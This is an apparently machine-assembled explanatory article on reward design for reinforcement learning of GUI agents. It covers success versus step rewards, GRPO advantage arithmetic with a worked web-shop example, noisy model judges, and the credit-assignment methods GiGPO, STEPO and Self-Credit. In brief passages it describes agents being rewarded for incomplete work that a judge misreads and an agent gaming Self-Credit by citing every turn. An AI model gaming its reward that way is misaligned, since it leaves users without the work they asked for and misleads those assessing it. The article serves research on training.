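# Reward granularity in reinforcement learning for interface agents: one success signal or many reward terms

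## How interface agents are trained by reward

An interface agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by operating the graphical interface of a phone, web browser or desktop computer. The user writes an instruction in ordinary language, and the agent follows it using clicks, keystrokes and scrolls, much as a person would. Researchers also call these systems GUI (graphical user interface) agents, web agents or computer-use agents.

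Many interface agents learn partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that preceded a high reward. The simplest design gives one reward at the end of the attempt, 1 for success and 0 for failure. Developers can also split the reward into scores for each step or milestone, or into separate scores for things such as click accuracy, efficiency and harm to anything outside the task. The choice matters because training pushes the agent towards whatever the reward measures, which may not be quite what the user wanted.

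### What the agent sees and does

At every turn the agent receives the instruction and a view of the current screen. The view can be a screenshot or text. The text can be the underlying structure of a web page or the accessibility tree, an outline of buttons and fields that software exposes for screen readers. Sager, Meyer and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 agents in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* and found the field moving from text to images. They favour the move because page structure varies a great deal from site to site, and research versions of it are often unrealistically clean, while a screenshot is the same kind of input everywhere.

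The agent responds with one action, such as a click at a pair of coordinates, some text to type, a scroll, or a declaration that it has finished. The harness, ordinary software around the model, turns that action into a real mouse or keyboard event and captures the next screen. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) report in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of agents on long tasks, that the same model completes measurably longer tasks inside a better harness, so a high score is not always due to training.

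In an invented example, a customer of a web shop asks an agent to change the delivery address on the desk lamp ordered on 3 March, and gives the full new address. The customer has two open orders for a desk lamp. The newer one, a gift for someone else, is at the top of the orders page, where a careless agent will open it instead. Each order's page has a "Change address" button next to a "Cancel order" button, which cancels the order immediately in a way the shop cannot undo.

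A competent attempt takes 12 steps. The agent clicks the account icon, chooses "Your orders", scrolls past the newer order, opens the one from 3 March, clicks "Change address" and chooses "New address". It types the street, the town and the postcode, clicks "Save", scrolls up to check the address now shown, and stops. Each action, together with the screen it leads to, is one step. The record from first screen to last is a trajectory, which older reinforcement-learning texts call an episode.

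### The task as a decision problem

*Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of task as a partially observable Markov decision process. The shop's true state includes its order database, the customer's login session and the current state of the network. An action changes the true state, with some randomness from slow pages and late updates. The agent sees only the screen, which shows part of that state.

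A blank address form, for instance, may look the same for either of the two orders. Only the earlier click shows which order the form belongs to, so the agent has to choose its next action from the history of screens and actions, not just the latest screen. The policy is the rule that turns this history into probabilities for the next action. In a modern agent, the policy is the model, and training changes the model's weights to make some actions more likely and others less likely.

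According to Hu and colleagues, the agent usually receives a reward of 1 when it completes the task and 0 at every step before that. They give the length of these trajectories as 50 to 200 steps. Training aims to maximize the expected total reward, sometimes with a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

A verifier decides whether the agent completed the task. In the lamp example, a script could look up the 3 March order in the shop's database and compare its address with the one in the instruction, though this check would miss a cancelled gift. Other verifiers check the final web address or the contents of a form, or use a second model to judge the last screenshot. Hu and colleagues say interfaces have an advantage over free-form writing because they often leave evidence that can be checked, but they do not assume that a reward based on this evidence is complete or hard to game.

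### From World of Bits to vision-language models

Reinforcement learning was applied to graphical interfaces well before large language models were. In 2017, Shi and colleagues built World of Bits, a set of web tasks that an agent could learn by trial and error. In 2018, Liu and colleagues introduced a larger collection, MiniWoB++, and a method called workflow-guided exploration. An agent that clicks at random almost never finishes a task, so it has almost no rewards to learn from. Liu and colleagues extracted loose outlines from human demonstrations ("click a text box, then type something") and, without changing the reward, limited the agent's exploration to actions that fit an outline. The agents of this period were small networks on synthetic pages. According to Hu and colleagues, they often overfitted to particular layouts and could not follow complicated instructions.

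From 2023 on, researchers turned to vision-language models, which process images and text together and already encode some information about what a "Save" button does. Researchers now used reinforcement learning to adjust a capable model instead of training one from scratch. ByteDance's UI-TARS agents are typical in that they learn first from examples of correct behaviour and then from reward.

Interface agents now do well on short tasks. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results for a widely used set of desktop tasks, listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August 2026. The successor to that benchmark, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by Mengqi Yuan and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong, is much harder. Its tasks average more than 250 agent steps, compared with fewer than 30 in the original. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates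 that they take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In early December 2026, the top entry on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 at its highest effort setting, completed 44.33% of the 108 tasks. That may be the upper end of a range, since Snorkel AI also lists the same model at the same setting at 31.43%, without explaining the gap. Steel.dev, which collects published scores, warns that both the tasks and the grading differ between releases of the benchmark.

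The leading entry also has a higher score, 77.67%, which gives partial credit on tasks that average about 27 checkpoints each. The lower score counts only tasks in which the agent passed every checkpoint. The same attempts can therefore look like mostly failures or mostly sound work, depending on the grading. These are test scores, not training rewards, but a developer who trains an agent must also choose whether to give credit for partial success.

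### From a reward to a change in the model

A reward of 1 is more informative on a task the agent nearly always fails than on one it nearly always completes. Training methods therefore use the advantage, which is how much better an attempt scored than some standard of comparison. Older methods such as PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) train an additional model, the critic, to predict the reward, and use its prediction as the standard. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made popular, has no critic. It samples several attempts at the same task and compares each with the group.

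For a group of G attempts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j - \mu)^2}$$

Here μ is the group's mean reward and σ its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Training then adjusts the model's weights to increase

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} \hat{A}_i \, \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid x)$$

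where x is the task, oᵢ is the i-th attempt and π_θ is the policy, so that the logarithm reflects how probable the model finds the actions it took. A positive advantage makes those actions likelier in future and a negative one makes them less likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from a reference version, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training.

Suppose the agent attempts the lamp task eight times and the verifier issues only a success reward.

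| Attempt | What happened | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changed the right order in 12 steps | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | Opened the newer order, went back, changed the right one | 1 | +1.73 |
| 3 | Filled in the right form correctly, stopped without saving | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Changed the newer order | 0 | −0.58 |
| 5 | Changed the default address in the account settings | 0 | −0.58 |
| 6 | Saved the right order with a wrong postcode | 0 | −0.58 |
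| 7 | Opened the right order and clicked "Cancel order" | 0 | −0.58 |
| 8 | Scrolled up and down the orders page until it ran out of steps | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. Two attempts lie 0.75 above it and six lie 0.25 below, so the average squared distance is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) / 8 = 0.1875, and its square root, σ, is 0.433. Dividing each attempt's difference from the mean by σ gives an advantage of 1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. Some training code divides by G − 1 instead of G inside the square root, which would make these advantages 1.62 and −0.54. If all eight attempts had earned the same reward, every difference would be zero and the group would contribute no signal.

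In this basic form, every step in an attempt gets the same advantage, which is computed for the attempt as a whole. The nine correct steps of attempt 3 become less likely along with the premature stop. Attempt 2's detour into the wrong order becomes more likely because the attempt ended well. Attempt 7, which destroyed an order, gets the same negative advantage as attempt 3, which changed nothing.

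### Two directions in which a reward can be finer

Chen and colleagues sorted 1,547 papers on long tasks and conclude that a single success signal at the end becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and that researchers respond by creating signals for individual steps. This conclusion is based on a literature review, not an experiment, and it covers only one of the ways a developer can divide a reward.

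Rewards for interface agents vary in when they are given and what they measure. A developer can score a trajectory once, at a handful of milestones (intermediate conditions that count as progress), or at every step. The score can measure correctness, format (whether the model wrote its action in a form the harness can execute), position (whether a click landed on its target), efficiency (usually the number of steps), and safety (whether the agent avoided harmful or irreversible changes on the way). When a reward has several components, each one is called a reward term.

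The two directions are independent, as the success reward and four common alternatives show when applied to the lamp.

| Design | When the score comes | What it measures | In the lamp task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success reward | End of trajectory | Correctness | 1 if the 3 March order has the new address, otherwise 0 |
| Milestone reward | A few points on the way | Correctness of partial progress | A quarter each for opening the right order, reaching its address form, filling it in correctly and saving the correct address (saving a wrong one earns nothing) |
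| Process reward model, a model that scores steps | Every step | Progress, as the scoring model judges it | A high score for opening the 3 March order, a low one for opening the newer order |
| Action reward with several terms | Every step | Format, type of action, position | Points for a valid command, for choosing to click, and for hitting "Change address" |
| Success reward with costs | End of trajectory | Correctness, efficiency, safety | 1 for success, less a little for each surplus step and a lot for any cancelled order |

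Hu and colleagues sort rewards by the source of the score: a fixed rule, a general language model acting as judge, or a model trained for scoring. This classification is independent of reward granularity, since a fixed rule can score a single click and a judge can issue one verdict on a whole trajectory. The designs also differ in the time and setup they require. A success reward requires the agent to attempt the task through to the end, and a single step on a live interface can take between half a second and two seconds. A click reward needs only a recorded screen with the correct target marked, so training can proceed without a live interface.

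A finer reward does not necessarily improve credit assignment, which means working out which steps were responsible for an outcome. The verifier issues the reward, and the training method then uses it to assign credit. Suppose the developer adopts the four lamp milestones but adds them up into one total per attempt. The eight rewards become 1, 1, 0.75, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, with a mean of 0.4375 and a standard deviation of about 0.41. The advantage of attempt 3 rises from −0.58 to +0.76, which reflects that it was better than most. But training still applies that one number to every step in the attempt, so the decision to stop without saving becomes more likely, along with the nine good steps before it.

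A training method can also credit individual steps using a single success signal per attempt. Attempts 1 and 4 both reached the same orders page, where one went towards the 3 March order and the other towards the gift. A method that compares the two attempts at that page can credit the difference in outcome to that choice, using only the original rewards of 1 and 0.

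## What a single pass-or-fail reward teaches

An agent trained on a success reward learns from the verifier's result, even when that result is wrong. The two common kinds of verifier, scripts that read the application's state and models that evaluate the final screen, have different weaknesses.

### Checking with a script

A script that reads the shop's database can distinguish attempt 1 from attempt 3, in which the agent never clicked "Save". Scripts like this are accurate but slow to write. For *ComputerRL* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025), ten annotators with master's degrees wrote desktop tasks and their checks. They made vague requests precise, prepared the files each task needed and, for some tasks, supplied a finished document or spreadsheet for the script to compare with the agent's. Their guidelines included a warning against checks that pass when the agent has changed nothing.

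*ProRe* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this much manual work rules out hand-written checks for large-scale training. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), who built the CUA-Gym collection of training tasks, also name the shortage of tasks with deterministic rewards as the bottleneck. One way around it is to build the software along with the check. Alibaba's Qwen team made imitation web services whose internal state a script can set, inspect and reset (*Qwen-CUA*; Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2026). With these and a range of desktop applications, the team assembled about 40,000 tasks that a script can check.

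### When a model judges the screen

A model judge needs no script for each task. In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) gave the open model Qwen2-VL-7B only the instruction and the last screenshot, and asked for a yes or a no. Such a judge could easily pass attempt 3 of the lamp task, which ends on a form that contains the right address. Attempt 4 ends on an order for a desk lamp with the new address, and only the order date shows the mistake.

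A judge can also miss a success. Dai and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to take two photos. Even a person could not tell from the final camera screen whether both photos exist, so they send another agent to look in the photo gallery before the judge decides. Checking is easier than doing the original task. On one set of Android tasks, the agent they tested completed 66.7% of the checking tasks and 53.6% of the original ones. With this extra evidence, the system reached an average accuracy of 93.7% on more than 3,000 recorded attempts.

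Even a judge that is usually right may not be accurate enough on hard tasks. Suppose a judge fails 10% of successful attempts and passes 5% of failed ones, and the agent completes a task 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 attempts, 50 succeed and the judge passes 45 of them. The other 950 fail, and the judge passes about 47. The judge is right nearly 95% of the time, yet slightly more than half of the rewards go to failed attempts.

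Sumyk and Kosovan treat the verdict as a noisy version of the true reward. Write r* for the true outcome and r̃ for the verdict, both 0 or 1. Let e₊ be the probability that the judge fails a successful attempt, and e₋ the probability that it passes a failed one. Then the average verdict for a given true outcome is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = e_- + D\,r^*, \qquad D = 1 - e_+ - e_-$$

D measures how informative the judge is. At D = 1 it makes no mistakes, and at D = 0 its verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Solving for r* gives a corrected reward,

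$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - e_-}{D}$$

which equals the true reward on average, provided that D is above zero and the two error rates are right. The researchers estimated the rates on tasks that they kept out of training, 20 for each of 42 applications on each operating system.

Their figures for Linux imply that the judge failed about 52% of successful attempts and passed about 25% of failed ones, so D is only 0.23. The correction then turns a "yes" into a reward of about 3.3 and a "no" into about −1.1. The reward for a single attempt can be badly wrong, and only the average over many attempts is correct.

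The agent was UI-TARS, which they trained with PPO, separately for each operating system. Its success rates were:

| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld (Linux) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| Raw verdicts | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Corrected verdicts | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

Even training on the raw verdicts helped on all three benchmarks, so an agent can still learn from a fallible judge. The correction added 5.1 points on average, but only 1.4 on OSWorld, or about five of its 369 tasks. When one model learned all three systems together, the correction added 1.4 to 2 points.

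The reason the correction helps is unclear. It moves every "yes" to one new value and every "no" to another, without identifying which verdicts are wrong. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that such a change does not affect policy-gradient training in expectation, though it can affect stability in practice. In GRPO it would cancel out exactly, because subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation undoes any shift and any positive rescaling. A developer who uses GRPO therefore needs a better judge, or at least error rates that differ between attempts in the same group.

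If the judge wrongly passes attempt 3 in the lamp group, that attempt's advantage rises from −0.58 to +1.29, and training makes stopping without saving more likely. The advantage of each of the two real successes falls from +1.73 to +1.29 because the group now appears to have three successes.

### Groups with no signal

Even a perfect verifier often gives GRPO nothing to work with, because a group of eight successes or eight failures carries no signal. When the agent completes a task with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of this is

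$$P(\text{no signal}) = p^8 + (1-p)^8$$

Larger groups help, at the cost of more attempts:

| Success rate p | No signal, 8 attempts | No signal, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 85% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% |
| 25% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.01% |
| 90% | 43% | 19% |

p falls quickly as tasks get longer. As a rough model, take an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can never recover from a mistake. It would complete a 12-step task 89% of the time and a 250-step task 8% of the time. At 8%, about half of all groups of eight would be wasted, and each would have used eight long attempts on a live interface. Real agents recover from some mistakes, so their success rate falls more slowly with task length.

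With noisy verdicts, these groups can reinforce failed attempts. The judge from the earlier example passes 5% of failed attempts, so it has a 34% chance of passing at least one in a group of eight real failures. If it passes exactly one, that attempt receives an advantage of +2.65, which is higher than the advantage of either real success in the lamp group.

Developers therefore raise the success rate p before they start reinforcement learning, and then choose tasks of suitable difficulty. Lai and colleagues first trained their agent to imitate about 180,000 steps from other models' successful attempts. In their test of each training stage, this doubled the agent's OSWorld score from 15.2% to 31.9% before it had received any reward. The Qwen team runs each candidate task eight times and keeps it only if one to seven attempts succeed. The formula above gives the chance that a task is dropped,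 which is about two thirds for a task with a 5% success rate. Amazon AGI Lab's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* suggests concentrating on tasks the agent completes roughly 30–70% of the time. Within that range, a group of eight attempts has less than a 6% chance of giving no signal.

This selection saves computing time, but the success reward then mostly improves the agent on tasks it can already do occasionally. For tasks the agent still cannot do, the Qwen team goes back to demonstrations from stronger teacher models and from people.

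### One advantage for every step

Even when a group contains both successes and failures, the advantage shared by all steps of an attempt can be misleading. In the lamp group, it is misleading for the most important decision, which order to open first.

| First order opened | Attempts | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March order (correct) | 1, 3, 6, 7 | 0 |
| Newer order (wrong) | 2, 4 | +1.15 |
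| None | 5, 8 | −1.15 |

Four attempts opened the right order straight away. One succeeded, and three failed later because of a missing save, a wrong postcode and a cancelled order, all unrelated to this click. The advantages of these four attempts add up to zero. Two attempts opened the wrong order, and one of those recovered and succeeded. Training on this group alone would make the misclick more likely and leave the probability of the correct click roughly unchanged.

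With enough groups, errors like this tend to average out. If agents that open the wrong order succeed less often than agents that open the right one, the misclick will get the lower average advantage. But that takes many attempts, and in a long task the effect of one click is hard to detect among the effects of all the others. Averaging also won't lower the advantage of a detour from which the agent always recovers, since the success reward is the same with or without it.

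Amazon AGI Lab describes the same problem from its own training. Penalizing every step of a failed attempt can suppress generally useful skills, such as correct navigation before a later mistake. The lab recommends partial credit where the verifier can provide it, but reports no measurements of how much this helps.

Sharing one advantage across all the steps of an attempt is nevertheless common. The Qwen team's system cuts long attempts into overlapping pieces that fit in the model's memory, and each piece gets the reward of the whole attempt. The training method in *EvoCUA* (2026) likewise copies an attempt's advantage to all its steps. *SeekJudge* (2026) is a more surprising case because its judge scores individual steps, but the framework then averages those scores into one reward for the attempt, so every step still shares one advantage.

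### Longer attempts can count for more

If the training code copies one advantage to every step and averages over all steps in a batch, longer attempts get more weight, whether they succeed or fail. A 12-step attempt contributes its advantage 12 times and a 3-step attempt 3 times, so the longer attempt has four times the weight. Suppose the lamp agent has a limit of 30 steps. Attempt 8, which only scrolled, has almost as much influence as attempt 1, the clean success. It contributes 30 × −0.58, or about −17, compared with 12 × 1.73, or about +21.

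Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) came across this effect while studying something else in *How Complete Must an Environment Be to Train a Capable GUI Agent?* They trained a small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, in two versions of a phone app simulator. One had complete apps, and the other left out functions that a task did not need, such as the stopwatch when the task was to set an alarm. When both agents were tested in the complete apps, the one trained in the pruned version scored 56.1% and the other scored 51.6%.

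Unexpectedly, the gain came from tasks that were identical in both versions. On those, the agent trained on the pruned version had 128 successes out of 213, against 101 for the other agent. On the tasks whose apps the researchers had pruned, the two agents were level, with 96 and 97 successes out of 183. One model learns all the tasks, so the researchers suspected that training on the pruned tasks was affecting its skill at the others, and that the length of the attempts was responsible.

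To test this, they changed only the weighting. Let Tᵢ be the number of steps in attempt i, N the number of attempts, and ℓᵢₜ the contribution of step t, which includes the advantage. The usual average and the alternative are

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i T_i}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\ell_{it} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\ell_{it}$$

In the first, every step counts equally. In the second, every attempt counts equally, however long it is.

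The researchers continued training one partly trained agent in four ways, pairing each version of the apps with each weighting. To see how much it had retained, they tested it on 153 instances of tasks that it had practised earlier but that were absent from this last stage. Before this stage, it had succeeded on 81 of them.

| Weighting | Complete apps | Pruned apps | Pruned minus complete |
|---|---|---|---|
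| Every step equal | 62 | 80 | +18 |
| Every attempt equal | 80 | 70 | −10 |

Pruning looks like a clear improvement when steps are weighted equally (+18 successes out of 153) but a mistake when attempts are weighted equally (−10). The difference is 28 successes, or 18.3 percentage points, and it went in the same direction for all three random seeds. A researcher who had tried only one weighting would have drawn a confident conclusion about the apps, and the other weighting would have contradicted it.

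Wang and colleagues attribute the result to detours. In the complete apps, the agent sometimes wandered through functions it did not need and still succeeded, and the usual average gave these long successes a lot of weight. The habit then spread to other tasks, and of the 24 earlier successes that this agent lost, 21 turned into loops. Part of this account is well supported. Equalizing the weight of attempts on the pruned tasks alone brought the agent in the complete apps back from 62 to 79. If long successes were the whole problem, equalizing only the successful attempts should have been enough, but it brought the agent back only to 64. Equalizing only the failures gave 66, so the weighting of long failures evidently matters too.

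The experiment covers one small model in one simulator, and neither weighting is always better, since weighting attempts equally hurt the agent in the pruned apps. Existing systems also differ in their weighting. Lai and colleagues average over all steps. Amazon AGI Lab advises against letting long attempts dominate, because long failures can outweigh the rest of the signal. The Qwen team's formula divides each attempt's contribution by the amount of text the model generated, although a long attempt can still supply several training samples.

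### The case for the success reward

The main advantage of a single success reward is that the developer has to describe only the result. An agent could reach the address form through the orders page, a search box or a link in the confirmation email. A script that reads the order database gives the same reward for all three routes, and for any other successful route that the developer never thought of. A reward for particular steps has to assume something about the right path, and if that assumption is too narrow, the reward penalizes good solutions. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only one reference path through each task, success fell by 10.5 points.

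The success reward also stays closer to what the user wants. A finer reward can give an agent points for opening the right order or clicking accurately even if it never changes the address. With a success reward and a sound verifier, the agent can only score by changing the address. The weaknesses described so far are mostly slow and noisy learning, which developers can reduce with more attempts, better starting models and better-chosen tasks.

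Several strong systems have learned this way. In *ComputerRL*, each correctly formatted action in a successful attempt receives 1, and everything else receives 0. Apart from the format condition, this is a success reward copied to every step. In the stage-by-stage test, a first round of reinforcement learning raised the OSWorld score from 31.9%, reached by imitation, to 42.0%. Progress then stalled as the agent's choices became less varied. Retraining the agent on a mixture of its own past successes left the score at 41.5% but restored some variety. A second round of reinforcement learning then raised it to 45.8%. The paper's best agent, with 9 billion parameters, reached 48.9%, compared with the 42.9% listed for OpenAI's agent at the time. However, it could also call software functions directly, which made a large difference. Giving GPT-4o the same ability, without any training, raised its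 score from 11.2% to 26.2%.

In *EvoCUA-1.5*, Huang, Xue and colleagues (2026) also trained an agent on verified outcomes at the end of each task, using a step-level algorithm that keeps the balance between attempts. The agent completed 63.2% of OSWorld-Verified, more than other open-weight models of similar size. The 9-billion-parameter agent from *ComputerRL* scored 48.0% on the same benchmark. The systems differ in size, data and much else, so these results don't isolate the effect of the reward, but they strongly suggest that interface agents can become competent without step rewards.

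### What laboratories disclose

Alibaba's *Qwen-CUA* paper gives the most detail. A script inspects the final state and returns a score between 0 and 1. The script checks several criteria separately on tasks where partial completion is meaningful, and gives a plain pass or fail on the rest. The team does not divide the score among the steps because the score measures the final state, not any individual action.

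The resulting agent scored 86.2% on OSWorld-Verified, up from 73.3% for the earlier Qwen3.7. On the much longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0, it fully completed 18.5%, up from 2.5%. Much of this improvement may come from new demonstrations and software environments. In the last round of reinforcement learning, the score on a separate set of test tasks rose only from 0.734 to 0.770, then fell to 0.762. That round took about five days on 512 Nvidia H200 processors and ran 1,000 updates, each using up to 2,048 attempts.

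Other companies disclose less. Amazon's account covers partial credit, task selection and the need for reliable verifiers, but not the reward formula of any particular model. Microsoft's *Fara-1.5*, by Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, describes verifiers that judge whether automatically generated demonstrations succeeded, so a success check can also help produce training examples. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) credits reinforcement learning with teaching its browser agent to reason, correct errors and adapt to unexpected events. Its training section does not describe the reward, so outsiders cannot tell whether those skills came from a single success signal or from finer-grained rewards.

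## Assigning credit to steps without new reward terms

Several training methods try to tell good steps from bad ones even though the verifier checks only whether the task was completed. Some compare attempts that reached the same point and then took different steps.

### Comparing attempts that reached the same screen

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) keeps GRPO's comparison between whole attempts and adds one between individual steps. Its method, GiGPO, groups the moments when different attempts were in the same state and compares the agent's next actions by how each attempt ended.

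In the lamp task, attempt 1 succeeded cleanly in 12 steps, attempt 2 succeeded in 14 after a detour to the newer order, and attempt 4 changed the newer order and failed. If these three attempts form a group, GRPO gives every step of the two successes an advantage of +0.71 and every step of the failure −1.41.

GiGPO starts from those same numbers. It then finds that the top of the orders page occurs four times in the three trajectories, since attempt 2 returned to it. For each occurrence it computes the discounted reward that followed,

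$$R_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k$$

where T is the attempt's last step, r_k the reward at step k, and γ a discount factor of at most 1. With a single success reward at the end, this is γ raised to the number of steps still to come, or 0 if the attempt fails. The step's advantage compares that figure with the others from the same screen, and the total adds the two levels together:

$$A^{\text{step}}_t = \frac{R_t - \text{mean}}{F}, \qquad A_t = A^{\text{attempt}} + \omega\, A^{\text{step}}_t$$

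F is either the group's standard deviation or 1, and ω sets the weight of the step comparison. Feng and colleagues used ω = 1 throughout. The results below for the four moments at the top of the orders page use γ = 0.95 and the standard deviation for F, and are rounded only at the end.

| Attempt and step | Action | Discounted reward | Step advantage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, step 3 | Scroll on | 0.63 | +0.65 | +1.36 |
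| 2, step 3 | Open the newer order | 0.57 | +0.42 | +1.13 |
| 2, step 5 | Scroll on | 0.63 | +0.65 | +1.36 |
| 4, step 3 | Open the newer order | 0 | −1.72 | −3.14 |

In attempt 2, the misclick now receives less credit than its correction two steps later. This difference comes only from the discount, because the detour delayed the reward by two steps.

The comparison is more useful one screen later, on the newer order's page, which attempts 2 and 4 both reached. Attempt 2 went back, while attempt 4 clicked "Change address". In a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation turns any difference into +1 and −1, so the totals are +1.71 for going back and −2.41 for continuing. GiGPO therefore identifies the step where attempt 4 missed its chance to recover, using only the final rewards.

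The same division can exaggerate trivial differences. If two successful attempts diverge at some screen and one finishes a single step sooner, they would also get +1 and −1. Setting F to 1 avoids this, and Feng and colleagues found that it raised success on their harder tasks and made little difference on the others.

GiGPO still scores a step by everything that happened afterwards. In the full group of eight, the later failures of attempts 3, 6 and 7 lower the score for scrolling on. Even without attempt 8's aimless scrolling, scrolling on would have an average discounted reward of about 0.25, against 0.28 for opening the newer order, so the wrong choice would still score slightly higher.

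### How much GiGPO gains

Feng and colleagues tested GiGPO on two text-based simulations, a shopping site called WebShop and a household called ALFWorld. They trained two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (Huo, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reprints another team's later results for the same models. Each cell below gives the success rate with GRPO and then with GiGPO.

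| Benchmark and model size | Feng and colleagues (F = 1) | Later results |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop, 1.5 billion parameters | 56.8% → 67.4% | 71.4% → 73.8% |
| WebShop, 7 billion | 66.1% → 75.2% | 75.0% → 78.4% |
| ALFWorld, 1.5 billion | 72.8% → 86.1% | 77.9% → 90.9% |
| ALFWorld, 7 billion | 77.6% → 90.2% | 83.3% → 94.3% |

GiGPO's gain over GRPO in the household simulation stayed at 11 to 13 points. On the shopping site, which is closer to an interface agent's work, the gain shrank from about 10 points to about 3, mainly because GRPO did much better in the later runs. Part of the original lead there was therefore probably due to a weak baseline. GiGPO needs no extra attempts or models, and it added only about half a second to training iterations of about six minutes.

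There is less evidence for agents that work from screenshots. *ClawGUI* (Tang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained a phone agent with 2 billion parameters on 64 parallel Android emulators. On 117 tasks from the MobileWorld benchmark, the agent's success rate was 11.1% before training, 14.5% after training with GRPO and 17.1% after training with GiGPO. The two methods differ by only three tasks (17 against 20), and sampling error alone gives each score a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

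It is also unclear whether GiGPO produced the difference. Tang and colleagues label the reward "binary" in the GRPO run and "dense" in the GiGPO run, and their system includes a process reward model. If only the GiGPO run used that model, the runs differed in both reward and credit assignment. The result is compatible with a modest benefit from GiGPO but can't establish one.

### When screens do not repeat

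GiGPO depends on finding the same state more than once. If no state recurs, the step advantage is zero everywhere and the method reduces to GRPO. Most states did recur in ALFWorld, where fewer than 35% of the groups of steps sharing a state had only one member at the points in training that Feng and colleagues examined. Early in training, however, more than a fifth of the groups had ten or more members, which the researchers attributed to the agent taking invalid actions and getting stuck in loops.

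Screenshots often don't repeat exactly, unlike text descriptions of a simulated kitchen. A clock, an advertisement or a half-loaded image can make two views of the same orders page differ. *EvoCUA* reports that the same sequence of actions can lead to different screens because of delays, network fluctuations and small rendering differences. Matching screenshots are even rarer in long tasks, because attempts that diverge early may have little in common afterwards.

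Feng and colleagues suggest matching states that are similar instead of identical. On a graphical interface, this creates the opposite risk of grouping states that differ. The blank address form can look the same for both orders, so a matcher that relies on appearance would group attempts 1 and 4. The agent types the correct street in both, but one attempt fails because of an earlier mistake, so the same action receives +1 in one attempt and −1 in the other. A matcher that could read the application's internal state would tell the two forms apart, but live websites seldom expose that state.

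### STEPO: balancing attempts of different lengths

STEPO (Step-Level Policy Optimization) addresses a different problem, which arises when a developer splits trajectories into steps for training. The agent in *EvoCUA* keeps only its most recent screenshots in full and reduces older steps to a line of text. Training on an attempt's final context would therefore miss what the agent saw at intermediate steps. STEPO makes each step a separate training sample, with the context the agent had at that step.

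To keep longer attempts from counting for more, STEPO divides the attempt's advantage by its number of steps T before handing it out:

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{\hat{A}_i}{T_i}$$

In the original group of eight, each step of attempt 1 gets 1.73 / 12, or +0.14, and each step of attempt 8 gets −0.58 / 30, or −0.02. Their total weights are +1.73 and −0.58, instead of +21 and −17.

*EvoCUA* lists two expected benefits: successful attempts get shorter, since a short success has more credit per step, and failing attempts explore for longer. The second could be a drawback, because each step of aimless scrolling gets only a very small penalty. Despite its name, STEPO does not score steps individually, so the misclick in attempt 2 gets the same +0.12 as the other 13 steps. The method is similar to weighting attempts equally, which helped in one version of Wang and colleagues' phone simulator and hurt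 in the other.

STEPO's benefit is hard to quantify. *EvoCUA* plots STEPO well above GRPO when training a 32-billion-parameter agent, but the GRPO run trained only on final trajectories, so the graph doesn't separate the effect of training on every step from the effect of dividing by length. The researchers also say that they had not yet trained for long enough or tested broadly, and that STEPO takes a lot of compute because it multiplies the number of model updates. Huang and colleagues later included STEPO in EvoCUA-1.5, but that agent's benchmark score reflects the whole system, which also filters tasks by success rate, replays difficult successes and includes some impossible tasks.

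### Self-Credit: asking the agent which steps mattered

Long attempts can overflow a model's memory, so some agents periodically replace the older part of their history with a summary. In *Self-Credit*, Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026) make the agent cite in each summary the earlier turns (which correspond to steps here) that supplied important evidence. The cited turns become candidates for extra credit.

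An agent could exploit this by citing everything. Self-Credit therefore checks each citation against the other attempts at the same task and multiplies the turn's advantage by a weight. The counts in this table include the attempt being checked.

| Advantage of the attempt | Attempts that cite a matching turn | Weight on the cited turn |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | At least two successes and no failures | Large boost |
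| Positive | At least one failure | 1, no boost |
| Positive | Any other case | Ordinary boost |
| Negative | At least two failures and no successes | Stronger penalty |
| Negative | Any other case | 1, no change |

Turns that the agent does not cite keep their original advantage. The final reward remains binary, apart from a penalty for malformed summaries or citations. This reward alone determines whether a turn becomes more or less likely, and the weights affect only the size of the change.

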